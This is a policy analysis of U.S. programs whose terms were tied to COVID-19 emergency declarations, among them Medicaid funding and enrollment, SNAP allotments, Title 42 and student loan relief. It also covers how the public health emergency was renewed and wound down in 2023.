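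Total enrollment fell by much less than 25 million because new people joined and some of those removed came back. By May 2024 it was 81 million, about 13 million below the peak. The drop was smaller than the 17 million KFF had expected over roughly the same period, even though the reviews removed more people than forecasters had predicted. KFF's *Medicaid Enrollment & Spending Growth* put enrollment at 77.7 million in June 2025, still 9 percent higher than before the pandemic.

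In survey data, the overall uninsured rate was the same in 2023 as in 2022, although the rate for children rose. For much of 2023, most of the reviews had not yet happened, so that year's rate is weak evidence of their full effect. The results for children are more worrying, because forecasters had expected a larger share of children than adults to remain eligible. By May 2024, 12 states had fewer children enrolled than before the pandemic. Tolbert and Corallo conclude that some children may have lost coverage while they still qualified.

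### Weighing the link to the emergency

The best argument for what Congress did in March 2020 is that it got money to states quickly. States were expecting their tax revenue to collapse just as more people needed Medicaid. KFF's *Key Questions About the New Increase in Federal Medicaid Matching Funds* points out that a higher matching rate uses Medicaid's existing payment system. The government didn't have to design a grant program or judge applications, and the increase was retroactive to January 1, 2020.

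Nobody in March 2020 could have chosen a sensible end date. CBO's scenarios ranged from an emergency ending before March 2021 to one lasting beyond September 2021. If Congress had picked a date in the middle of that range, it would have needed to pass several extensions, at the risk of lapses like those that later interrupted telehealth. Congress avoided such lapses for three years by tying the program to the PHE.

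Continuous enrollment also kept people's coverage stable. Normally, some people lose Medicaid and rejoin within months, often because their income changed briefly or they missed a form. The condition stopped most of this for the length of the emergency. Congress then made a narrower version permanent. Since January 2024, every state has had to give children in Medicaid and CHIP 12 months of continuous coverage, whether or not an emergency is in effect.

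The main objection is that a PHE doesn't measure what states need. The matching increase was 6.2 percentage points in every state and every quarter, whether unemployment was high or low. CBO warned in 2020 that the length of the declarations wouldn't necessarily indicate how severe the pandemic was at any particular time. KFF reports that state economies recovered quickly from the first shock and then produced record revenue growth, but the full increase continued until March 2023.

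The unknown end date made it hard for a state to budget for a whole year, because hundreds of millions of dollars depended on whether the PHE was renewed for another 90 days. The Secretary must also have known how much money was at stake in each renewal.

Critics also objected to covering people who no longer qualified. The Foundation for Government Accountability calls the condition "Medicaid handcuffs," because a state that wanted the money had to keep ineligible people enrolled. Tolbert and Corallo, who are much more sympathetic to the policy, agree that it raised spending and kept some people enrolled who may not have been eligible.

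States could legally have left in any quarter, but they would have lost the increase immediately, while the savings from removing people would have arrived slowly as they worked through the reviews. This may help explain why every state was still taking part in 2023, including those where Clemens and Mahajan estimate that costs exceeded the extra money. The backlog of reviews grew as the emergency continued, which made leaving harder.

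The abrupt ending was the easiest flaw to avoid, because Congress had included a phase-down in its previous funding increase, after the 2008 financial crisis. The 2020 law had none, and Congress added one only in a second law almost three years later. On balance, it made sense to use the PHE to start the program, but not to decide how long it should last.

### Tying the money to unemployment

Unemployment is the most common alternative trigger, because job losses add people to Medicaid and reduce the taxes that pay for it. Congress has tried part of this idea. The Congressional Research Service describes two earlier increases in federal Medicaid funding, neither of which depended on a health emergency.

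| Approach | Size of the increase | What decides its length | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 law | 2.95 points for every state | Fixed dates covering five quarters | Same help for every state; Congress must act first |
| 2009 law, as amended | 6.2 points for every state, plus more for states with higher unemployment | Fixed dates covering nine quarters, then steps down to 3.2 and 1.2 points | Congress must act first and may have to extend it |
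| 2020 law, original terms | 6.2 points for every state | The COVID-19 PHE | No measure of need; sudden end |
| Permanent unemployment formula | Varies by state | The state's unemployment rate | Misses health costs that rise without job losses |

Under the last approach, Congress would write the formula once, and it would apply in every later downturn. Suppose the federal government covered an extra percentage point of a state's Medicaid spending for every point by which the state's unemployment rate exceeded 5 percent. In April 2020, CBO projected a national rate of 12 percent for that spring and 9 percent at the end of 2021. A state with those rates and $5 billion in quarterly spending would receive an extra $350 million a quarter at first and $200 million a quarter by the end of 2021. The payments would fall faster if the state's economy recovered faster than CBO expected, and last longer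 if it recovered more slowly, without a vote in Congress or a decision by the Secretary.

The 2009 law was a compromise between this approach and an equal increase. Every state could count on 6.2 percentage points, which made the law easier to pass and to budget for, and the states in most trouble got additional money based on unemployment. A formula based only on unemployment would target the money better, but states could lose help quickly when the unemployment rate dropped, even if their tax revenue took longer to recover. Congress could soften this by averaging the rate over several quarters or limiting how far the payment can fall at once.

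Unemployment is still an imperfect measure of the costs of continuous enrollment. Clemens and Mahajan's results suggest that those costs depended heavily on a state's regular matching rate, which unemployment doesn't reflect. Congress could instead have paid the states' full share for each person who stayed enrolled only because of the condition. But states would then have had to determine who no longer qualified, and the condition was meant to spare people those checks during a pandemic.

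A formula based on jobs also can't show when it is safe to resume eligibility checks. That depends on whether people can get and return the forms, whether agencies have enough staff, and whether losing coverage would make an outbreak worse. Unemployment could be low during a deadly wave of disease, or high for years after one. Congress would do better to separate the two parts of section 6008. A PHE could start the enrollment protection for a limited number of months, and extending it would require a separate finding. The original law would also set out a phased return to normal checks. The extra money could start at the same time, at a flat rate, and switch to an unemployment formula after the first few quarters.

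## Food aid, border expulsions, student loans and other rules tied to an emergency

Medicaid was one of many programs that depended on the COVID-19 declarations. Congress also used them to start extra food aid, free virus tests and higher hospital payments. The CDC used the public health emergency to set an end date for its border order, and the Education Department relied on the national emergency to suspend student loan payments. Two newer rules, one for private Medicare plans and one for Medicaid work requirements, add conditions meant to keep their emergency provisions close to the actual disaster.

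| Measure | Declaration it depends on | Who created the link | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra food benefits | COVID-19 PHE and a state declaration | Congress | Congress stopped them after February 2023 |
| Free COVID-19 tests under private insurance | COVID-19 PHE | Congress | With the PHE on May 11, 2023 |
| 20 percent more for Medicare hospital stays | COVID-19 PHE | Congress | With the PHE on May 11, 2023 |
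| Border expulsions | None to start; the PHE set the end date | CDC | With the PHE on May 11, 2023 |
| Student loan relief | National emergency | Congress gave the power; the Education Secretary used it | Congress ended the payment pause in summer 2023; the Supreme Court stopped the debt cancellation |
| Out-of-network care in private Medicare plans | Any of several federal or state declarations, plus disrupted care | CMS | After care recovers or the declarations end |
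| Exception from Medicaid work requirements | Presidential declaration under the NEA or Stafford Act | Congress, with limits added by CMS | Usually with the month in which the disaster ends |

### Extra food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy groceries. In March 2020, section 2302 of the Families First Act let states pay these households extra benefits, known as emergency allotments. A state could do so only while both the COVID-19 PHE and its own COVID-19 emergency or disaster declaration were in force. The Agriculture Secretary had to provide the money if the state requested it and supplied enough data.

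At first, the Agriculture Department raised every household to the maximum benefit for its size. That gave nothing to the poorest 40 percent, who already received the maximum. From April 2021, every household in a participating state got at least $95 a month, according to CBPP's *Temporary Pandemic SNAP Benefits Will End in Remaining 35 States*. (CBPP, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, is a think tank that supports more aid for low-income families.)

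Poorer households still gained less. In fiscal year 2023, the maximum regular benefit for a family of three was $740 a month. A family with a regular benefit of $300 got $440 extra, while a poorer family already receiving the maximum got $95. CBPP estimated the average extra benefit at $98 for households with no income and $303 for those just above the poverty line.

Eighteen states stopped the payments early by ending their own emergencies, starting with Idaho in spring 2021. *The effects of SNAP emergency allotments on state-level SNAP benefits and enrollment* (Steffen and Kim, 2024) compares them with the states that kept the payments. Stopping early cut the average household's SNAP benefit by about $183 a month. The abstract gives this figure per beneficiary, but the data are by household. The share of the population enrolled in SNAP fell by about a third of a percentage point.

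Seventeen of the 18 states had Republican governors. After allowing for each state's political leaning, population, unemployment and SNAP policies, Steffen and Kim found that states with Republican governors were about 33 percentage points more likely to leave. Unemployment didn't predict which states left, but Steffen and Kim used the 2019 rate, so this is weak evidence about whether states that recovered faster from the pandemic left sooner.

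Kentucky was the exception. Its Republican legislature ended the state's emergency over the veto of Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, who had warned that more than half a million Kentuckians would lose food aid. So legislators knew about the effect on SNAP when they voted. But a state emergency also gives a governor unusual powers, and legislators who wanted to end those powers had to cut food aid too.

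*Associations Between Ending Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Emergency Allotments and Food Insufficiency* (Richterman, Roberto and Thirumurthy, 2023) used about 3 million responses to Census Bureau surveys from August 2020 to February 2023. Where the extra payments ended, the share of SNAP recipients who sometimes or often lacked enough food in the past week rose by 5.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 21 percent. Across all respondents, the relative increase was 5 percent.

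Two of the paper's checks make it more likely that the effect is real. Food problems weren't already growing faster in these states before the payments ended, and they didn't rise significantly among households with incomes above $100,000 that weren't on SNAP. But most of the same states also cut off extra federal unemployment benefits early, in 2021. That change would also have had little effect on high-income households, so comparing them with SNAP recipients can't fully separate the effects of the two cuts. A household that loses $183 a month in grocery money will plausibly run short of food more often, but the 21 percent figure is less certain than the direction of the effect.

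In December 2022, Congress removed the link to the PHE and ended the extra SNAP benefits in the remaining states after February 2023. This stopped the payments more than two months before the PHE ended, whereas a fixed date for telehealth had kept the relaxed rules going beyond the emergency. CBPP put the SNAP payments at about $3 billion a month by then, so families probably missed out on between $6 billion and $9 billion that the original terms would have allowed. Congress used the savings to help pay for a permanent summer grocery program for about 30 million children.

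The 2020 law also suspended most of SNAP's time limit, which normally restricts many adults without children to three months of benefits in three years unless they work or train. The suspension, in Section 2301, lasted until the end of the month after the PHE ended and didn't require a state declaration. An unemployed adult in Idaho therefore lost the extra money in 2021 but could avoid the time limit through June 2023.

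Section 1101 paid for groceries to replace school meals. It required a COVID-19 PHE and covered only children who would otherwise have received free or reduced-price meals and whose school had closed or cut its hours for at least five days in a row. The closure requirement matched the actual loss of meals much more closely than a governor's declaration did, but it was harder to apply. Congress later let states use "simplifying assumptions" about which schools were open, and for summer benefits the law treated participating schools as closed.

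### Free tests and higher hospital payments

Section 6001 of the Families First Act required private health plans to cover COVID-19 tests without copayments or prior approval. The requirement took effect automatically and applied to any test provided during the COVID-19 PHE. Plans also had to cover the part of a doctor's visit that led to a test.

Congress let the Health, Labor and Treasury Departments set the details through informal guidance. In January 2022, they used that guidance to extend coverage to home Covid tests. Insurers had to cover up to eight a month for each person, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal and Health Care Repercussions* (2023). A plan that also supplied tests directly could limit its payment for tests bought elsewhere to $12 each. At that price, a family of four could claim up to $384 a month.

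The CARES Act also required health plans that had no negotiated rate with a laboratory to pay the cash price the laboratory posted online. This made it easier for patients to get tested anywhere, but gave laboratories outside a plan's network little reason to charge less.

When the public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023, private plans could start charging for COVID-19 tests again. People on Medicaid kept free tests until September 30, 2024, because a 2021 law extended their coverage through the end of the first calendar quarter that began at least a year after the emergency ended. Congress wrote no such wind-down period for private plans, even though people with private insurance were no less likely than people on Medicaid to catch or spread the virus in June 2023.

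The CARES Act also raised Medicare's payments to hospitals, but only for inpatients diagnosed with COVID-19. The Network for Public Health Law describes this more broadly, as a 20 percent increase in the payment rate for hospitals. Medicare pays most hospitals a base rate multiplied by a weight for the patient's condition, and the increase applied to the weight. With a base rate of $6,500 and a weight of 2, the increase would raise the payment for a stay from $13,000 to $15,600.

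From September 2020, CMS also required hospitals to have a positive test in the patient's record. A hospital with no COVID-19 patients received nothing extra, and total payments fell whenever admissions fell, without a new law or a decision by the Secretary. The PHE determined only when the increase ended. This was still a crude cutoff, because a patient discharged on May 12, 2023, needed as much care as one discharged the day before.

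### The border expulsion order

The CDC's border order is usually called "Title 42," after the part of the U.S. Code that contains public health laws. It rests on a 1944 statute that lets health officials stop people from entering the country if a disease abroad creates a serious danger that those people would bring it in, for as long as officials consider necessary. Because the legal test is the danger of disease crossing the border, the CDC could have issued the order without an emergency declaration.

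The CDC issued its first order in March 2020. Border officials used it to expel people more than 2.8 million times, usually without letting them apply for asylum. The number of people expelled was smaller, because many were expelled more than once after trying to cross again.

The version of the border expulsion order in force from August 2021 was to end when the PHE expired or when the CDC determined that the order was no longer needed to protect public health, whichever came first. The CDC made that determination in April 2022 and planned to end the order on May 23. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the CDC from ending the order because it hadn't asked for public comment first, so the order stayed in force.

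In November 2022, another federal judge, in Washington, DC, ruled that the expulsion policy itself was unlawful. Nineteen states asked to join that case to defend the policy. On December 27, the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to keep the policy in place while it considered whether the states could join. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, arguing that courts shouldn't prolong an order written for one emergency because elected officials had failed to deal with a different one, the number of people arriving at the border.

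The administration then announced that the PHE would end on May 11, 2023. It told the Court that the order, which was tied to the PHE, would lapse the same day, leaving nothing to decide. The Court canceled oral argument and, on May 18, disposed of the case as moot without ruling on whether the states could join.

The Louisiana ruling had blocked the CDC's decision to end the order, but it didn't prevent the HHS Secretary from letting the PHE expire. The automatic end date was useful for that reason. Its drawback was that each time the Secretary renewed the PHE for hospitals, insurance coverage and other domestic programs, the renewal also postponed the end of the expulsions. By 2022 the virus was spreading throughout the United States, so the PHE could still be justified at home even if people crossing the border added little to the danger.

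### Student loan relief

The Higher Education Relief Opportunities for Students (HEROES) Act of 2003 lets the Education Secretary "waive or modify" federal student aid rules during a war, military operation or national emergency declared by the President. This power doesn't depend on a PHE. The changes are meant to keep affected people from ending up financially worse off on their loans because of the emergency.

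Congress wrote the law mainly for soldiers, but it also covers anyone who lives or works in a disaster area declared in connection with a national emergency. During COVID-19, every state had a major disaster declaration, so nearly every borrower qualified. Neither the emergency declaration nor the disaster declarations showed whether a particular borrower had lost income.

The pause on student loan payments and interest began in March 2020. The CARES Act required it through September, and the Education Department then extended it repeatedly under the HEROES Act. At 5 percent interest, a borrower who owed $30,000 saved about $1,500 a year, and one who owed $200,000 saved $10,000. The largest savings could therefore go to doctors and lawyers with large loans who had kept their jobs.

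In August 2022, the department announced that it would cancel up to $10,000 in student debt for individuals with incomes below $125,000, or up to $20,000 if they had received a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for low-income students. The plan would have canceled about $430 billion, including the entire debts of 20 million people. The Congressional Research Service lists both the pause and the planned cancellation among actions that relied on the national emergency.

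In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the HEROES Act didn't allow the cancellation. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to "modify" a rule covers only modest changes, and that the department had in effect created a new program. He wrote that the department hadn't simply waived a rule either, because it had replaced the existing conditions for canceling a loan with its own. He added that the Court would expect clear permission from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance.

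Justice Elena Kagan argued in her dissent that the majority had read the power too narrowly. She reasoned that Congress can't foresee every emergency, so it gave the Secretary broad wording on purpose. Legislatures do write emergency powers for that reason, but under her reading, a single presidential declaration could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in permanent relief without a vote in Congress. The majority's reading is safer for an emergency power, although it leaves officials unsure how large a change counts as modest.

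The Court limited what the Secretary could do even under a valid declaration. It didn't decide whether COVID-19 was still an emergency or rule on the payment pause, which outlasted the national emergency by more than four months. The department had extended the pause while the courts considered the cancellation plan, so by then its length depended more on a lawsuit than on the pandemic. Congress ended the pause in a June 2023 law on the federal debt limit, and interest resumed that September.

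### Private Medicare plans and disrupted care

Many people get Medicare through private plans, known as Medicare Advantage, which usually pay less or nothing for care outside their network of doctors and hospitals. A flood can close the nearest hospital in the network, so during disasters CMS requires plans to cover care at other facilities, charge members the same as for in-network care and drop referral requirements.

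Originally, a declaration by the President, the HHS Secretary or a governor triggered these duties. That worked well enough for a hurricane, but during COVID-19, plans across the country could be required to cover out-of-network care for years, even where the hospitals and clinics in their networks were operating normally.

CMS revised the rule in 2022 to require a disruption of access to health care as well as a declaration. A disruption exists when members can't reach the plan's providers, or those providers can't deliver needed care, so that the plan falls short of normal standards in its area. The duties continue for 30 days after the disruption or all declarations covering the area end, whichever comes first, which gives patients in the middle of treatment some time to move back to the plan's network.

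The Network for Public Health Law says the out-of-network duty ended with the PHE in May 2023. Under the revised rule, a plan whose network was working normally could have stopped earlier. The new condition reflects patients' needs better but is easier to dispute. A plan knows more than CMS about whether its network is working, and it saves money if it concludes that nothing is wrong. Regulators would need to check those judgments during a disaster, when they have the least time.

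### The exception from Medicaid work requirements

The 2025 budget law requires many adults to work, study or do community service for at least 80 hours a month to get or keep Medicaid. States must start applying the requirement by January 1, 2027. It mainly affects the about 20 million people in the group that the Affordable Care Act added to Medicaid. Parents of young children, people with serious health problems and several other groups are exempt.

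People may be unable to work 80 hours in a month when a hurricane has closed their workplace. Congress therefore let states excuse people in any county with an emergency or disaster that the President has declared under the NEA or the Stafford Act. A PHE alone isn't enough, so the exception wouldn't apply if HHS declared one for a new disease and the President made no declaration.

The details are in CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on July 31. CMS had to decide when an emergency "exists," which was not simple to determine from either presidential declaration.

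Many national emergencies have no clear location and last for years. CMS cited the emergencies over the southern and northern borders, the supply of energy, and Americans held hostage abroad. On a literal reading, the border emergencies could excuse everyone in every state that touches Mexico or Canada from the work requirement for as long as the emergencies last. CMS therefore counts a national emergency only where it affects people's ability to meet the requirement.

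A state that wants to use a national emergency must notify CMS, which will review how the state applies the exception. CMS assumes in one passage of its explanation that it must approve the exception first, but the regulation mentions only notice and review. A fact sheet from CMS (2026) leaves out the extra condition and refers to an emergency or disaster declared by the President.

The statute doesn't contain the extra condition either. CMS relied on its power to set standards for states' hardship procedures. Its reading fits an exception that Congress labeled "short-term," but a court might decide that CMS narrowed the law too far.

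Stafford Act declarations never expire, so CMS based the exception on FEMA's incident period. The exception covers every month that includes any part of that period. If a storm lasts from March 25 to March 30, residents don't have to meet the requirement for March, even if the President doesn't issue the declaration until May 1. A state can ask CMS for more months if it shows that barriers remain, such as closed businesses or damaged roads.

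FEMA's emergency period for Washington's 2026 wildfires ran from August 1 to August 29, so the exception would have covered August in the six counties the President named. Someone whose workplace burned down on August 20 would have needed an extension from CMS to be excused for September.

The state must apply the exception automatically, and residents don't have to prove that the disaster affected them. This will excuse some people who could have worked, but it spares the state from checking thousands of cases while its own offices may be closed.

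Under the new rules, the exception doesn't exist until a disaster is declared, so a late declaration could leave people without coverage. A person who appears not to have met the requirement has 30 days to respond before the state denies or starts to end coverage, but a declaration can take longer. CMS mentions an Alaska landslide on August 25, 2024, for which the President declared a disaster on November 13, 80 days later. During such a gap, a state could turn away an applicant, who could reapply after the declaration but might go without coverage in the meantime.

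States can also decline the hardship exceptions, but a state that accepts them must offer the disaster exception along with those for hospital stays and distant medical treatment. Indiana has declined them, according to *CMS Releases New Guidance on Medicaid Work Requirements; Public Comment Period* (2026), which cites a Georgetown University tracker. A presidential disaster declaration there wouldn't excuse anyone from the 80-hour requirement through a hardship exception.

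Participating states can also ask CMS to excuse people in counties with high unemployment. The threshold is 8 percent or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower. With national unemployment at 4 percent, a county would qualify at 6 percent. This part of the exception needs no emergency declaration, so it could help people after a large factory closes.

The rule is new, and CMS has already issued corrections to it, on June 29, 2026, according to the Rural Health Information Hub. States have little experience with these exceptions, and the first large disaster of 2027 will be the main test of how the exceptions work.

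### Matching the condition to the harm

Of the COVID-19 measures, the hospital payment increase matched the hazard most closely while it lasted. Hospitals received it for each patient they treated for the disease, so total payments rose and fell with admissions. The school-meal benefit was close behind, because children qualified by losing meals. The PHE made both programs available, but recipients also had to meet a separate condition to get the money.

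The extra SNAP benefits depended on two declarations but on no such fact. Requiring the state's declaration was a weaker safeguard than it appeared. A governor might know more about local conditions than the HHS Secretary, but the governor's party predicted which states left, and the grocery money depended on a declaration that also controlled many other powers. A second declaration is useful only if the official making it has to consider the need the program is meant to meet.

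The student loan pause had a similar problem on a national scale. A presidential emergency and a disaster area covering every state made nearly every borrower eligible, including those whose incomes had risen. Title 42 was different because its statute already had a test that suited the hazard. The CDC applied that test in 2022 and found the order was no longer needed, but litigation kept it in place until an unrelated decision about the PHE ended the order.

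More exact conditions take time to check, which can defeat the purpose of emergency aid. In March 2020, nobody could have quickly sorted more than 40 million student loan borrowers by how badly the pandemic had hurt them, so a blanket pause for a few months was reasonable. It became harder to defend after a year or two, when the Education Department could have asked borrowers about their incomes, as it already did for income-based repayment plans.

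The best conditions use information that officials already have. Hospitals record diagnoses on their Medicare claims, and state Medicaid agencies know which county each enrollee lives in. An agency can act on these records within days, without asking people in a disaster to fill out forms. If no record of the harm exists, Congress could let the declaration start aid for everyone and require a narrower test after a few months.

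## Renewing or ending an emergency that many programs depend on

Every 90 days during the COVID-19 pandemic, the HHS Secretary had to decide whether to renew the public health emergency. By 2022, that decision also determined whether states kept their extra Medicaid money, whether private insurers had to pay for virus tests, and how long border officials could keep expelling migrants. The only test in Section 319 is whether an emergency exists. The section doesn't specify whether the Secretary should consider what would end without a renewal.

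The Congressional Research Service lists thirteen renewals: three in 2020, four in 2021, four in 2022 and two in early 2023. In *Time to Wind Down Remaining COVID Relief*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower federal deficits, estimated the combined cost of the extra Medicaid money and the enrollment condition at $90 billion for 2022, or about $22 billion for each 90-day renewal.

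### The promise of 60 days' notice

In HHS's *Public Health Emergency Message to Governors* (2021), sent that January, Acting Secretary Norris Cochran promised states 60 days' notice before the PHE ended, which no law required. He also said the PHE would probably last through the end of 2021, which meant at least three more renewals. That forecast was reasonable because vaccination had barely begun, but Cochran also pointed out that the extra Medicaid money would expire with the PHE and said HHS wanted to give states more stable budgets.

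The promise meant that HHS had to make each decision about 30 days into a 90-day term. For the PHE due to expire on October 13, 2022, officials had to predict by mid-August how widespread the virus would be in the fall. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Secretary Becerra Will Extend the PHE Again* (2022) explained in May that if the deadline passed without a notice, a renewal was coming.

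A Secretary who has to decide that early has good reason to renew. If the renewal proves unnecessary, the Secretary can let the PHE expire 90 days later. Ending it too soon is harder to reverse, because a new determination would bring back the standing powers but might not revive temporary laws that Congress had tied to the original COVID-19 determination.

### Health reasons and other reasons

Some renewals had a strong health case. In July 2022, more than half of Americans lived in counties where the CDC considered the health system at risk of being overburdened, according to *Covid-19 public health emergency extended in the US* (McPhillips, 2022). Hospitalizations were the highest in months, and an administration official cited a fast-spreading variant called BA.5.

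The Star Tribune reported that HHS renewed the public health emergency that April even though federal health officials had described the country's position as favorable, with fewer COVID-19 patients in hospitals than at any time since the early weeks of the pandemic. Seitz reported in *Biden administration extends COVID-19 public health emergency* that the administration renewed the emergency again in October because it expected a winter spike, although deaths and infections were falling.

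Officials also talked about the powers that the PHE made available, and some of this was part of the health judgment. In Roll Call's *Administration faces risks in decision on public health emergency* (2022), Secretary Becerra asked whether COVID-19 would surge again if the government withdrew its telehealth powers. A Secretary can fairly ask whether losing a power would make an outbreak worse, but the effect on a state's budget is not evidence about the disease.

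For two decisions, officials gave reasons of this second kind:

- **November 2022.** HHS had signaled in August that it would let the PHE expire in January, according to Malay Mail (2022). It then decided not to. One official gave two reasons to Aboulenein and Mason (2022), in *U.S. COVID public health emergency to stay in place*: a possible winter surge, and the need for more time to move tests, vaccines and treatments to the private market.
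- **February 2023.** Becerra's last renewal letter, HHS (2023), went to governors on February 9. The PHE already ran to April 11, which was 61 days away, so he could have kept the 60-day promise without renewing. He renewed anyway to give states 90 days, and wrote in the same letter that the country could "transition away from the emergency phase."

So the last renewal, at least, was mainly a way to manage the PHE's end. The letter reported that since the peak of the Omicron wave in January 2022, daily cases had fallen by 92 percent, deaths by more than 80 percent and new hospitalizations by nearly 80 percent. Those figures support ending the PHE, but they don't explain why it ended in May 2023 and not a year earlier, when hospitalizations were already very low. A Secretary who wanted to continue it could have cited other figures. *Out Like a Lion* (Hodge 2023) reports that COVID-19 was still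 killing almost 495 Americans a day in early 2023, a rate of about 180,000 a year.

Medicaid may have kept the PHE going before Congress cut the link between them on December 29, 2022. This is an inference from the timing, since the White House announced the end of the PHE 32 days later. Route Fifty's *End Nears for Covid Public Health Emergency* (2023) reported that, because of that law, the ending would affect states much less than many had feared.

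But there are other explanations. Officials had debated ending the PHE in the summer of 2022 and saw "dwindling benefits" in continuing it, according to Politico's *Biden Team Eyes End Of COVID Emergency Declaration And Shift In Covid Team* (2023). The new Republican majority in the House was also about to vote on ending it. Discussions in August 2022 included concern about the message that ending the PHE would send while the country had more than 100,000 cases a day (Messerly, Mahr and Cancryn, *Biden administration planning to extend Covid emergency declaration*, 2022). The planned renewal would also last past the midterm elections, but that timing alone isn't evidence that the elections influenced the decision.

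The administration made the question much harder to answer by refusing to publish criteria for ending the public health emergency. One senior official told Messerly and colleagues, "It will end whenever the emergency ends."

### The governors' letter and H.R. 382

On December 19, 2022, 25 Republican governors asked President Biden to let the PHE expire in April. In their *Joint Letter to President Biden on the Public Health Emergency* (Montana Governor's Office, 2022), they argued that the emergency phase was over and quoted the President's remark that the pandemic was over. But most of the letter was about Medicaid. States had added 20 million people to the program and couldn't remove those who had found other insurance, which the governors said was costing states "hundreds of millions of dollars."

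The governors acknowledged the extra federal money but didn't subtract it from their costs. Clemens and Mahajan later estimated that states as a group gained slightly, although some lost money. The governors' complaint about the uncertain end date was stronger.

The American Hospital Association had lobbied on the other side, urging Becerra before the January 2022 renewal to continue the public health emergency so that hospitals could keep their section 1135 waivers and states could keep their Medicaid flexibilities.

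In August 2022, Republican Representatives Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Brett Guthrie also criticized the President for keeping emergency powers without a plan to unwind them, according to Ripon Advance's *McMorris Rodgers calls for an end to COVID public health emergency declaration*. Guthrie then sponsored H.R. 382, which would have ended the public health emergency on the day it became law.

The White House opposed the bill on January 30, 2023, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2023). Its arguments had changed since the year before. In March 2022, Biden, in *Statement of Administration Policy*, had threatened to veto a resolution ending the national emergency on the ground that the federal response was saving lives. The 2023 statement didn't argue that the virus still justified an emergency. It warned about what would happen if the emergency stopped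 suddenly, and the warnings varied in quality:

| White House warning | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| Tens of millions of people could abruptly lose health insurance | Poorly. Congress had already given the Medicaid terms their own dates |
| Millions of patients would lose telehealth services and medications | Partly. Most Medicare telehealth rules ran through 2024, but remote prescribing of controlled drugs still depended on the PHE |
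| Hospitals and nursing homes would have no time to retrain staff and change their billing | Well. They were using hundreds of waivers that would have ended at once |
| Border expulsions would stop immediately | Well, but this was a worry about migration, not disease |

Ten days later, HHS undercut the Medicaid warning by saying in its *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency Transition Roadmap* that the end of the PHE would not affect the process for restarting Medicaid eligibility checks.

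Medicaid was the governors' main reason for wanting the PHE to end and part of the White House's reason for wanting it to continue until May. Neither side spent much time on whether the country still had a public health emergency, which was the only legal question. H.R. 382 passed the House but never became law. Its companion, H.J. Res. 7, ended only the national emergency. It passed the House 229 to 197 and the Senate 68 to 23, according to AAMC.

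### The 2023 wind-down, step by step

Agencies should list every rule that depends on the emergency. During COVID-19, this was a large job even for one agency. FDA had issued more than 80 guidance documents about COVID-19, and 72 were still in effect in March 2023. CMS had to account for hundreds of waivers, and had published a first roadmap for the end of the emergency in August 2022.

**Agencies should check which declaration each rule needs.** Two of FDA's guidances on COVID-19 tests were set to last as long as the public health emergency. The tests relied on a separate finding for emergency use, which had no planned end date. In January 2023, FDA revised both guidances to last as long as that finding, so they wouldn't expire while the tests were still on the market.

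**Decide what to keep, extend or drop.** FDA sorted all 72 guidances in a notice of March 13, 2023, which GovInfo publishes.

| FDA's decision | Guidances | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with the PHE | 22 | Egg packaging, mammography standards | Supplies had recovered, other guidance covered the subject, or companies no longer relied on it |
| Keep for 180 days, then end | 22 | Ventilators, infusion pumps, restaurant menu labels | Companies and hospitals needed time to change back |
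| Keep for 180 days and revise | 24 | Vaccine development, face masks, blood donation | FDA wanted to keep the advice in some form |
| Leave in place | 4 | Virus tests, reports of side effects in a pandemic | They didn't depend on the PHE |

Only 31 percent of the FDA guidances ended with the public health emergency, and 64 percent were extended. Some of the device policies could last longer than 180 days under a separate transition plan. FDA could make most of these decisions itself because it had written the provisions tying the guidances to the emergency.

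**Advance notice.** HHS gave 90 days' notice of the date the PHE would end, but details about particular rules came much later. The timeline in HHS's *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* shows that CMS published answers to common questions about its waivers on April 26, 15 days before the PHE ended. It updated them on May 5 and again on May 19, eight days after the end. In February, HHS had said that DEA planned to prevent any gap in remote prescribing, but the extension of the remote prescribing rules came only on May 10, which left clinics one day to prepare for it.

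**Endings should be staggered.** Manatt Health's *Federal Declarations and Flexibilities Supporting Medicaid and CHIP COVID-19 Response Efforts* (2023), a guide for state officials, lists most of the Medicaid dates below. The others come from FDA and HHS.

| Scheduled end | What would end | How officials or Congress set the date |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2023 | Continuous enrollment | Fixed by law |
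| May 11, 2023 | Most section 1135 waivers | End of the PHE |
| July 10, 2023 | Emergency Medicaid experiments | 60 days after the PHE |
| November 7, 2023 | FDA's second group of guidances, apart from some device policies | 180 days after the PHE |
| November 11, 2023 | Changes to Medicaid home care, in states that had asked for more time | Six months after the PHE |
| December 31, 2023 | The last of the extra Medicaid money | Fixed by law |
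| May 11, 2024 | Extra take-home doses of methadone for opioid addiction | One year after the PHE |
| September 30, 2024 | Free COVID-19 tests, vaccines and treatment in Medicaid | End of the first quarter that began at least a year after the PHE |

The methadone extension was a good use of extra time. HHS had found that the larger supplies helped people stay in treatment without increasing methadone overdoses, and it wanted a year to make the change permanent by regulation. But staggering the end dates meant that a state Medicaid director had to track at least six deadlines.

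### Signs that an emergency has become hard to end

The most basic sign that many programs depend on an emergency is that it is hard to tell what will lapse when it ends. One month before the COVID-19 public health emergency ended, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that the effect on a particular program or waiver "may be difficult to determine." Some programs also depended on funding, another declaration or how an agency interpreted its own powers.

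For example, HHS said in its roadmap that device manufacturers' duty to report shortages would end with the PHE, although the statute's wording left that unclear. HHS also said that FDA was asking Congress to extend the duty beyond emergencies.

Section 1135 waivers last 60 days unless HHS extends them, but Manatt Health found that, as of April 2023, HHS had never expressly extended the COVID-19 waivers. On a strict reading, they needed about 18 extensions that HHS never issued. HHS treated the waivers as lasting until the end of the PHE, and hospitals relied on that. When everyone assumes that a power lasts as long as the main declaration, the power's own time limit can lose its effect without anyone noticing.

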